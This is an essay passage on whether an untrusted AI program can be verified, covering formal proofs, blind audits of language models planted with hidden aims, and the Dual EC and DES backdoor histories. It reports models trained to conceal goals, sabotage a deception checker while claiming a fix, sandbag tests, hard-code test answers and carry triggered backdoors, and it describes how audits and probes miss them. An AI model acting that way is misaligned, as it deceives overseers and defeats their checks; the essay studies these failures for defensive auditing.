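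It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers as on a clock, starting again after some maximum, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add *x* and *y*, we pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results. The *u* cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if we repeat this with new values of *u* and take the most common result, we will almost certainly get the right sum. This works even if the program always gets *x* + *y* itself wrong, because we hardly ever have it compute that sum directly.

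The trick works because we know enough about addition to break one sum into several random ones. The paper extends it to tasks where the correct answers lie close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as polynomials. We know of no similar mathematical structure in the task of running a hospital in its patients' interests.

### What the proof would have to say

The senders could spare us the search by including a proof with the program, an approach computer scientists call proof-carrying code. The supplier does the hard work of finding a formal proof that the code meets some condition, and the recipient checks each step mechanically. We would have to trust only our own proof checker, not the senders. Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI under such a rule would be unable to take safe actions whose proofs were too complex to check, but that limitation may be worth accepting.

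A more serious problem is deciding what to prove. A formal proof shows that a program satisfies a statement in a formal language, so someone would first have to define "acting in human interests" in that language. Agarwal points out that no such definition exists, and that calling a system "99% aligned" is meaningless without one. The senders could attach a flawless proof that their program helps its hosts, but their definition of help might include something harmful to humans, such as creating warm seas of ammonia.

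People have tried to write a definition. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collects dozens of attempts, most of them informal, such as that an AI "won't want to do bad things". One of the few mathematical ones comes from Worley. Let *U*_H(*x*) be how much humanity values an option *x*, and *U*_A(*x*) how much the AI values it. The AI is aligned with humanity if, for all options *x* and *y*,

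*U*_H(*x*) ≤ *U*_H(*y*) implies *U*_A(*x*) ≤ *U*_A(*y*).

In other words, whenever humanity likes *y* at least as much as *x*, so does the AI. Worley notes that humanity may not have consistent preferences, in which case *U*_H doesn't exist. An AI that is indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies the formula, since *U*_A(*x*) and *U*_A(*y*) are then always equal, even though it has no preference for the outcomes humanity prefers. Worley also wanted to let an aligned AI have its own preferences about things that don't matter to us, but the formula forbids this. If humanity values *x* and *y* equally, the condition applies in both directions, so the AI must value them equally too.

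Some philosophers think we can avoid choosing a single set of values by aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* finds this more plausible but argues that we would then have to define a fair process. Even narrow targets require judgement. Researchers who wanted to remove gender stereotypes from a language system tried to break its association between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female", and they had no theorem for deciding which associations to keep.

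A definition would also have to include facts about the world. The same paper describes a hypothetical AI that helps a company improve how a drug binds to a protein. This help looks harmless, but it could become dangerous if someone discovers a new pathogen that relies on a similar interaction. A proof that assumed no such pathogen existed would still be valid after the discovery, but it would no longer show that the help was safe.

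If we had a computable judge of the kind Melo and colleagues assume, we might hardly need to verify programs. We could run the judge on every answer and replace any it rejected with a harmless one. Melo and colleagues propose this for programs that always finish, and the combined system would be aligned by construction, at least by the judge's standards. They accept that the main difficulty is writing the judge. For the received program, the judge would have to predict from a blueprint for nanobots what the nanobots would do to us.

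### What people can prove today

Proofs are useful when the condition to be proved is narrow enough to write down. Yampolskiy's example is a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify completely from its source code. Tools such as Reluplex and Marabou can prove that a neural network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. These tools can take exponentially long in the worst case, but Agarwal considers them practical for networks of moderate size.

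Some proofs cover parts of systems that use large language models. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents machine-checked certificates for several narrow properties, including whether a system's sources support its answer and how sensitive it is to small edits in a text. None of these certificates would show that the model cares about people. Each certificate also applies only when its premises are true. In one test, the central premise of the certificate for sensitivity to edits held for 20–30% of short queries designed to cause trouble and 98–100% of long paragraphs.

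The most useful proof is often about the software around a model. A company that lets the unlabelled model make payments could route them through an ordinary program that sends no more than £500 a day. An auditor could prove that this program enforces the limit whatever the model does, without understanding the model's weights. The company would then know the most it could lose in a day, as long as the model had no other way to move money and did not persuade an employee to raise the limit. Engineers could also prove that the software in the box on the Moon never opens an outside connection. But Hippke and Learned expect the AI to get out by persuading its keepers, and a proof about the software would not cover what the keepers might do.

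## What audits of trained models have found

Nobody can prove that a large language model is safe in every situation, but people who have its weights can still inspect it for problems. Premise 2 of the sceptic's argument is that such inspection cannot in general settle what an agent will do. Researchers use blind audits to test how well inspection works in practice. One team trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit. A second team, which did not see the training, examines the finished model and tries to work out what is wrong with it. The first team then reveals the answer to show whether the auditors were right.

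### A model that played to its examiner

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, and human teams tried to find it. The aim was to exploit biases in reward models, which are AIs that developers often use to score an assistant's answers during training. A reward model might, for example, prefer answers that include some detail that makes them no better. The researchers also trained the language model to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the aim.

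Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI auditor that could chat with the same model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The auditor found the aim 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on its first idea. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the auditor's ability, because the researchers had also used this model while developing it. The tools for examining internal activity and searching the training data helped most.

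People who download the unlabelled model have no training data to search. The most encouraging result for them is in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI auditors a tool that turns a model's internal activity into English, and the auditors could use it to find the root of the misbehaviour without the training data.

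Auditors can also find many of a model's habits and miss the aim behind them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, then trained a small set of extra weights that made each copy describe its own. They attached these weights to an open replica of the Marks model, which has 52 known habits, and asked it 100 general questions. It described 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without the extra weights, but never said it was trying to please the reward model. One of the 16 was a habit nobody had taught it directly. An auditor who knew the aim could have predicted that habit, but one who knew only the other habits would have had to discover it separately. Alignment includes what an agent would do in new situations, so knowing its aim is much more useful than having a list of its habits.

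### Audits with innocent models

The auditors in the Marks game knew there was a hidden problem to find. Two later games mixed models that had a hidden problem with models that had none, and the two games had very different results.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues prepared five versions of an internal Claude model and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a crashing program that checks AI output for signs of deception, one saboteur emptied the program's lists of things to look for and said it had fixed the problem. An AI auditor staged about 2,100 conversations to test each model's behaviour, and a human researcher then had two hours to study the results. He correctly judged whether each of the five models was a saboteur, and was more than 97% sure about the three that were.

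The AI auditor's summaries identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded damning conversations with the other two, but averaging scores over many transcripts obscured these, and the researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for bad behaviour. The game was also fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one mentioned its "actual hidden goal" in its written reasoning.

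*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on purpose. Two of the five models did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and they had learned to make the mistakes a weaker model would make. The other three did not sandbag, but the team that made the models could give them distracting quirks, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

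The auditors, a team of three or four people, had a weaker model that they knew to be innocent for comparison. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying out prompts and measuring internal activity, they classified one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got right by accusing all five.

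The auditors were able to restore a sandbagging model's full performance by training it on a single correct answer to a test question. But the same training sometimes improved models that had not been sandbagging, so it was less reliable for detecting sandbagging. Users of the unlabelled model could use this method to find out how good it is at chemistry, but not whether it is aligned with their interests, because no single correct answer demonstrates alignment.

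### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark to try to get reliable success rates, which a game with five models and one team of auditors can't give. It has 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 example conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with ordinary conversations, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

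The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models have long surpassed. It could chat with each model it audited and use one extra tool, and it then made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many unfinished texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI gets the suspect to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
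| A second AI chooses the opening words of many of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 staged conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the suspect's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods get the model to talk in ways that its secrecy training did not cover, without looking inside it. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% with their extra weights, about the same as the best of these methods.

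Auditors' success depended at least as much on how the model had learned the behaviour as on which tool they used. Averaged over all the tools, they succeeded 51.3% of the time when the behaviour came from documents and the secrecy training was weak. When it came from example conversations and the secrecy training was strong, they succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Having the model continue unfinished texts worked more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, probably because such models readily produce similar text. Users of the unlabelled model would not know how it had been trained.

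Tools for looking inside the models helped a little with the easiest ones, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly worsened results on models with strong secrecy training. Part of the problem was that the auditor had trouble using what the tools found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the answers the tests expected into its code. A tool correctly pointed to internal activity related to the input and output of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The attempt to make models more honest hurt the audits because it often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on those.

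### How the tools look inside

As a language model reads, it turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, which the later steps of its calculation use. Researchers can record these numbers, but they don't come with labels. The simplest tool for interpreting them is a probe. To build one, a researcher collects the lists, **h**, from examples where the answer to some question is yes and from others where it is no. The question might be whether the model is doing something dangerous. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

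**d** = average of **h** (yes) − average of **h** (no)

The probe then scores any new activity by the dot product **d** · **h**. A high score means the activity looks more like the "yes" examples.

Probes did well against an early kind of planted misbehaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when they saw a trigger, and found that the misbehaviour survived ordinary safety training. Training the models on attempts to provoke the misbehaviour could teach them to hide the trigger better. Other researchers later built probes that detected when such a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes scored above 99%, which means that a probe would nearly always give a higher score to a random moment of misbehaviour than to a random ordinary moment. The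 probes worked even though the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger.

A probe like this can monitor a model in use, but it is much less useful for inspecting a model beforehand, because there is nothing to detect until the model meets its trigger. Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It caught 36 of 41 models with planted triggers that produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of them could have had the same result by luck. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised some of the examples that taught it the trigger, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

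Haselhorst and colleagues use a different method, which doesn't require a guess about what hidden behaviour the model has. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they run both models on other prompts and see where they still differ. In one test, the suspect model produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. The two models differed sharply on such prompts and somewhat on milder ones about the same books, so an auditor who had never heard of the trigger could have worked towards it from the milder prompts. However, this requires some of the test prompts to be close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

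Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their auditors a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two altered copies of the model under inspection. The first copy converts the model's internal activity **h** into an English description. The second reconstructs the activity from that description alone, giving **ĥ**. Training the pair reduces the error ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², so the first copy learns to write descriptions that contain the information needed for the reconstruction. The trained pairs recover about 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

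In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. Before it began the second line, a tool that describes the model's internal activity in text produced a description that included a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, made matching changes to the other rhymes, converted the edited text back into activity, and added the difference made by the edits to the model's own activity. The new line matched the change about half the time, usually ending in "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. The tool has also revealed cases in which Claude seemed to suspect, without saying so, that it was being tested. We would need this kind of evidence to learn more than passed tests can show.

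The descriptions also contain false claims. For instance, when a model reads about a royal dynasty, the description may name a king the text never mentions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that such errors persist because the second copy needs enough information to rebuild the activity, and training does not penalize a false addition that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims but found that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some audits. For now, an auditor can use the descriptions as leads but should check them by other means.

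### Liars, reflexes and believers

Many of these tools look for signs that a model is deceiving someone, but the planted models may not be deceiving anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare an opossum that plays dead with a poker player who bluffs. The opossum acts on instinct, while the poker player is thinking about what her opponent will believe. A model that misbehaves whenever it sees a trigger may be more like the opossum. If so, catching it shows only that a detector can recognise a reflex, and the detector might miss an agent that plans its deceptions. To test a detector properly, researchers would need examples that they were sure were planned deception, which Smith and colleagues argue they don't have.

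Detectors can also give false positives. Gupta and colleagues point out that a probe for deception may respond to villainous characters, role-play or a negative tone rather than to deception, and they found that probes flagged some honest text.

Audits may also miss an agent that sincerely holds a harmful aim, because it may have nothing to conceal. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models to be hostile in almost the same way, but the second also learned to reason that it was protecting people. Haralambiev reports that probes caught the first model more than 95% of the time and the second hardly ever, because they detect a conflict between what a model is doing and what it represents as good. The experiment used small models and a single topic, and the probe was rather unreliable, since in some measurements it flagged the unaltered model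 about as often as the second one. We also don't know whether the second model believed anything. But the reasoning is sound for probes that depend on inner conflict, which would miss an agent that sincerely believes its harmful aim is good.

To catch such an agent, auditors would have to find out what it is trying to achieve and judge that goal for themselves. A sincere agent might make this easier by telling them. For example, if the received program thought that everyone would be better off in warm seas of ammonia, it might say so when asked what it planned to do for us, provided that its use of the word "help" had made us curious enough to ask.

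Auditors can also read a model's written reasoning, as they did with the saboteurs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming less informative about what models will do. Wang, Low and colleagues expect the trend to continue as models become more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

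### From planted secrets to unknown ones

Suppose the unlabelled model has passed every test we can think of and reached the ceiling from our earlier example, with a 71% chance that it is aligned and a 29% chance that it is strategic. If an audit detects strategic models 59% of the time, as in the best results on AuditBench, and never flags an aligned one, a clean result raises the probability that the model is aligned to 86%. If the detection rate is only 22%, the average for the hardest models, the probability rises to 76%. More passed tests would not have raised it at all, but these gains are still far too small for a decision about a power grid, and the assumption that the audit never flags an aligned model is generous. Repeating the audit would help little if it kept failing for the same reason.

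Even these figures depend on conditions that recipients of an unknown agent wouldn't have. The AuditBench auditor always had a secret to find, and it would have produced ten guesses about a harmless model too. Users of the unlabelled model would then have ten suspicions and nobody to tell them which was right. They could test some of them by experiment. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model's internal activity led an AI auditor to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the model's answers to test questions confirmed it. But if none of the suspicions held up, the users would not know whether the model was harmless or the guesses had missed the problem. Almost everything about the received program would look suspicious at first. A few double negatives were enough to confuse AISI's auditors, and an alien program would presumably behave more strangely than that.

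The auditors were also looking for aims that humans had recently added to a familiar sort of model. The unlabelled model is at least of a familiar sort, so the same tools would run on it, and they may not need much adapting. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that a tool trained to describe one model's activity can produce useful explanations of another's. On three of their four sets of texts, describing only 5% of the positions in a text was nearly as good as describing them all, which makes long audits practical.

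An aim that developed gradually over the whole of training could be much harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief extra training changes only a small and fairly readable part of a model. Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar case. Their models described two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviours were planted after the tool was built, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviours had been in the original model all along. Users of the unlabelled model would face the harder case, because whatever its makers put into it was there before the users arrived. No rate measured on these benchmarks applies to a cryptographic backdoor.

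We might have to invent the tools for inspecting the received program from scratch, because it may not have anything that corresponds to a language model's lists of numbers. If it does, we could try to build a natural language autoencoder. Both halves of that tool begin as copies of the model under inspection and learn from summaries of human writing, so we would first have to teach the program English, then rely on an altered copy of it to describe what the original was thinking. The reconstruction error would give us some protection, since a large error would show that the description left a lot out, but we could not tell from it whether the missing part was something harmless, such as a theory of music, or a plan to escape.

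Finally, the auditors often had an unaltered model for comparison. If the makers of the unlabelled model started from a public one, as many people do, its users may be able to identify the original and concentrate on what changed, which would probably be their best chance of finding something. If the makers trained it from scratch, the users could try Haselhorst and colleagues' method with a public model from a different family, but they would have to assume that this other model was clean, and they would miss any fault common to both. The received program was not derived from any model on Earth. We could compare it with one of our own, but the two would differ everywhere, so the comparison would not show us where to look.

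## Inferring the makers' purpose from what they made

If we can't find out the received program's goals by inspecting it, we could try to infer what its makers intended, as we often do with ordinary objects. In 1802 the theologian William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. He was right that anyone who found one would infer a watchmaker, and most people would also infer that the watchmaker meant it to tell the time. Premise 3 of the sceptic's argument, that a finished object is compatible with many histories and purposes, is true even of the watch. It could be a stage prop or a hiding place for diamonds, but hardly anyone would think either likely. We need to know whether anything in the program could likewise make one purpose much more plausible than the others.

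### Forty ballots out of forty-one

Philosophers have studied such inferences mostly while arguing about God. In *The Design Argument*, Sober (2018) uses probability theory to assess two arguments for a divine designer, one from the complexity of living things and one from the laws of physics. His basic rule is that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if the first hypothesis makes it more probable than the second does.

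Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design*, apply the rule to Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official and a Democrat. His job was to decide fairly which party came first on the ballot, a position known to win votes. In 41 elections, he put the Democrats first 40 times. He said that he had drawn lots, but the judges did not believe him. Fair draws would favour the Democrats at least 40 times out of 41 about once in 52 billion attempts, whereas a cheating Democrat would produce a record like that almost every time.

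This inference works because we know what Caputo wanted. If a Republican had produced the same record, cheating for his own party would explain it even less well than chance does, and we would have to look for another explanation, such as a bribe.

The mathematician William Dembski proposed a method for inferring design without considering the designer's wishes. We first try to explain an observation by some regularity, then by chance, and if both fail, we accept design. Fitelson and colleagues object that the method leaves out how probable the observation would be if somebody had designed it. Even if the method were sound, it would be useless for the received program, because nobody doubts that somebody designed the program, and we want to compare one design hypothesis with another. Fitelson and colleagues give a similar case, in which a teacher receives two nearly identical essays. Either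 the students worked separately or one copied the other. Both explanations involve intelligent authors, so ruling out mindless chance would not help the teacher choose.

Sober's condition is that we need independent knowledge of what the designer wanted and was able to do. Without it, we can always invent a designer who wanted exactly what we see. Suppose the received program gives us a cure for malaria. Senders who wanted to rid us of disease would very probably have sent such a program, but so would senders who only wanted us to run it, since a cure is a good reason to run it. If the probability is 90% in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the cure doesn't change the odds between the two types of sender. We could raise the probability for the benevolent senders by assuming that they cared about malaria in particular, but our only evidence for that would be the cure.

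But we don't have to predict the program in detail. Fitelson and colleagues describe an urn in which either 10% or 1% of the balls are green. Someone draws ten balls, and seven are green. That would be surprising in either case, but if each ball goes back into the urn before the next draw, it is about 7.5 million times as probable with 10% green balls as with 1%. Similarly, any particular alien program would be extremely improbable whatever its senders were like. We would need some feature that is much more probable for one kind of sender than for the other.

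*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) argues that Sober's condition is too strict because it would rule out sound everyday reasoning. I think this is right about some cases. If a burglar opens a safe full of cash and takes only a letter, the police can infer that he wanted the letter, even if they had no earlier evidence that anyone did. But they can do this because their knowledge that burglars usually like cash takes the place of knowledge about this burglar, and we have no such general knowledge of senders.

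### Borrowing from makers we know

The philosopher Lydia McGrew replied to Sober in her 2004 paper *Testability, Likelihoods, and Design*, arguing that we can sometimes estimate how likely a designer would be to make an object without knowing the designer's motives or abilities. We can base the estimate on how often known agents make things of that kind.

Suppose astronauts find a metal plate on Mars engraved with the first hundred prime numbers. Even with no idea who made it or why, they can reasonably conclude that somebody engraved it, because people write down prime numbers fairly often and, as far as we know, wind and lava never produce lists of them. A strict reading of Sober's condition would rule out this conclusion, which is a good reason to read the condition less strictly.

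McGrew's approach could also help the users of the unlabelled model, whose makers are presumably human. The users could ask how often honest and dishonest developers publish a model without its training records. If the figures were 30% for honest developers and 90% for dishonest ones, the missing records would triple the odds that this model's developers were dishonest. There is at least a population of human developers to count, but the real figures would be hard to get because researchers can only count the dishonest developers they have caught.

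We know of only one species that writes software, so to infer the purpose of the received program's senders, we would have to extrapolate from humans to a mind with a different evolutionary history. This is safest when a human habit has a reason that would apply to anybody. Humans who want other people to run a program nearly always explain how to run it, and aliens would have the same reason to do so. But kind and selfish senders would both have that reason, so the instructions can't help us tell them apart. The habits that do distinguish kind people from selfish ones, such as a con artist's tendency to flatter and hurry his victims, depend on human psychology, and we have no grounds for expecting them in aliens. McGrew's reply therefore gives us good reason to believe that somebody made the program, but hardly any evidence about why.

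### What archaeologists can tell from stones

Archaeologists can learn a good deal about makers who are dead and often left no writing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chips that fly off when someone shapes a flint help archaeologists reconstruct how the person worked, and even something of how the person thought. A stone's form can also be evidence of how people used it, because even a stone that nobody has shaped soon becomes round if people keep hammering with it.

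The inference can fail at the first step, because natural processes sometimes break stones in ways that look deliberate, a particular problem for archaeologists who study the earliest tools. The inference can also fail later, when archaeologists are sure that an object is an artifact but can't work out its function. More than a hundred hollow, twelve-faced bronze objects survive from the Roman empire, each with round holes of different sizes and a knob at every corner. Casting them must have taken skill and money. The Romans were human and left a large literature, but no surviving text mentions these objects, and nobody knows what they were for.

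Historians are confident that the Antikythera mechanism, a corroded set of bronze gears that divers recovered from a Greek shipwreck in 1901, tracked eclipses. X-ray images indicate that one gear had 223 teeth, and eclipses repeat in a cycle of 223 lunar months. It is hard to think of another reason to cut such an awkward number of teeth. Historians could recognise the match because eclipses still follow this cycle. They know much less about why the device's owner wanted to track eclipses. It may have been to plan rituals, teach students or impress guests.

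We could similarly discover that the received program was extremely well suited to designing drugs, and still not know why the senders wanted us to have them. We could easily stop at the first discovery. In experiments described in the encyclopedia, people who saw an object that looked like a chair called it a chair, even though its maker had intended it as a plant stand. People would probably also call the received program a helper if it looked like one.

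### Two constants and a secret number

Cryptographers once had to judge the purpose of an algorithm's makers from a pair of numbers. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. They usually collect a small amount of real randomness and use an algorithm, called a pseudorandom number generator, to stretch it into a long series. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can predict the rest of the series and may be able to read messages whose secrecy depends on it.

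In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC for short. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve with a rule for adding points together. If the generator's state is the number *s*, it does the following:

1. It adds *Q* to itself *s* times to get the point *sQ*, and outputs most of that point's *x*-coordinate.
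2. It adds *P* to itself *s* times to get the point *sP*, and uses the *x*-coordinate as its next state.

Now suppose an eavesdropper knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. From the output, she can reconstruct *sQ*. Multiplying that by *d* gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

and the *x*-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state, so she can predict everything that follows. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but she can recover them by trying at most 65,536 possibilities.

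The number *d* always exists. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, moving forward 5 hours at a time from 0 takes you to 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 and back to 0. You visit every hour, so some number of steps *d* will take you to *P*, whichever hour it is. If *P* is 3, *d* is 2. The same holds on the curve because its number of points is prime, as seven is. But the curve has so many points that no known method could find *d* from *P* and *Q* in a reasonable time.

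The designers could still have known *d*. If they began with a secret number and calculated *Q* from it, they had the key to the generator, but if they picked *Q* without using such a number, nobody had the key. Both methods can produce exactly the same *Q*, so examining the two constants cannot show which method the designers used or whether anybody had the key.

Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, made this problem public in August 2007 in a short talk at a cryptography conference, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They replaced *Q* with a point they had made themselves, so that they knew the secret number. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They did not know how the real *Q* had been chosen, and they said in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door.

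That November, the security expert Bruce Schneier's article *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the issue to a wider audience. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and also helps to protect American ones. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm in the standard. That may have been true, but NIST could not have found such evidence in the constants even if somebody did have the numbers.

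### What the documents added

The evidence came from people and their documents. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace the history in *Dual EC*. In October 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, to ask where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that *Q* was in essence the public key for "some random private key", meaning someone had calculated it from a secret number. He added that the NSA had vetoed another way of generating *Q*, which he was not allowed to discuss publicly. The NSA later said it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way". In its standard, NIST explained how users could make their own constants but advised against it, and products that used other constants could not get the official certificate.

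The 2006 version of the algorithm let users mix extra input into the generator's state, which often prevented the attack. In March 2007, NIST added a step that made the attack possible again. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests that NIST had introduced the extra input without knowing about the back door, and that the NSA persuaded it to add the step after noticing that the input interfered with the attack. The step was officially meant to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done this better.

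In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in one of RSA's products.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the algorithm in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. This might explain why the NSA wanted to keep its own constants, but not why Johnson had to keep quiet or why the NSA paid a company to make other people use the algorithm.

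Project Bullrun, a website where Bernstein and his co-authors collect material about the case, lists separate events that a single deliberate attack would explain. A case like this becomes strong by accumulating such events. Four of them are the veto on discussing *Q*, the certification rule, the 2007 revision and the payment to RSA. If each were three times as likely with the NSA holding the key as without, and if they were independent, together they would multiply the odds that it held the key by 3⁴, or 81. They are not fully independent, since an agency that wanted certificates for its own devices might have had an innocent reason for more than one of them. But someone who believes the innocent explanation needs a separate explanation for each event it doesn't cover.

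The algorithm itself gave some cause for suspicion. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in 2006 outside cryptographers showed that its output was noticeably biased. The obvious fix was to output far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the back door. But honest designers might have accepted a slow generator because its security seemed to rest on a single well-studied mathematical problem. A 2004 presentation made roughly that case, promising "increased assurance". Kelsey tried to make the same argument in an internal draft, but admitted in a note that he was "really blowing smoke here" and needed help from someone who understood the attacks.

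Nobody has published *d*. To show that the attack worked on real software, Bernstein, Lange and others had to substitute their own constants. A small cluster of computers then broke one product's connections in under three seconds and took up to about three hours on another. Anyone who holds *d* could prove it by publishing the number, but someone who doesn't hold it could never prove that they don't. Similarly, if the senders of the received program were honest, they could not show us that they had kept no secret way of controlling it. If they were dishonest, the records that might expose them would be on another planet.

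### Tables that were better than they looked

An older cipher aroused similar suspicion, but the numbers in question turned out to have a good purpose. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt cash machine messages. The resulting cipher became a US standard in 1977, called the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It scrambles 64 bits of text at a time, using a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. In each round, eight tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four.

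IBM published the tables but did not explain how it had chosen the numbers in them. The NSA had given IBM technical advice, and many people suspected that the tables concealed a trap door.

In 1988 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began to investigate an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which they set out at length in a book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993). The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a way she has chosen. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Before a piece of a message, *a*, enters a table, DES combines it with some bits of the key, *k*, to give *a* ⊕ *k*. If the matching piece of the second message is *b*, the difference between the two inputs is

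(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key has cancelled out, so the attacker knows the difference that enters the table without knowing the key. If the table often turns that difference into one particular output difference, she can follow the most probable differences from round to round and eventually work out bits of the key.

DES resisted differential cryptanalysis remarkably well. *DES S-box Generator*, by De Meyer and Vaudenay, reports that Biham and Shamir noticed that almost any change to the cipher's substitution tables, even reordering the eight tables, made the attack much easier.

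Coppersmith (1994), a member of IBM's design team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the tables to defeat it. He listed the team's criteria. One is that if two inputs to a table differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two. Another is that for any given input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs may produce the same output difference. Each table that a difference passes through therefore cuts the probability of the attacker's predicted pattern by a factor of at least four, if we treat the tables as independent. After 20 tables, the probability is at most about one in a trillion. The best attack that Biham and Shamir found needed the target machine to encrypt around 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing.

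Coppersmith explained that IBM had kept the criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

Coppersmith was defending his own work, but readers did not have to take his word for most of this. Anyone can check the tables against the criteria, and other researchers had already worked out several of the criteria by studying the tables. The tables are also very unlikely to meet the criteria by chance. Each DES table has four rows, and each row is an ordering of the numbers from 0 to 15. There are about 21 trillion such orderings, and De Meyer and Vaudenay found that 60,834,432 of them, or about one in 344,000, meet the two criteria that apply directly to single rows. All 32 rows in DES meet both, which would have had a probability of about one in 10¹⁷⁷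 if someone had filled in the rows at random.

So somebody chose the tables very carefully. But until Biham and Shamir's discovery made the attack public, people who noticed these regularities could not be sure whether they were part of a safeguard or a trap door. Once the attack was known, people could see what the regularities were useful for.

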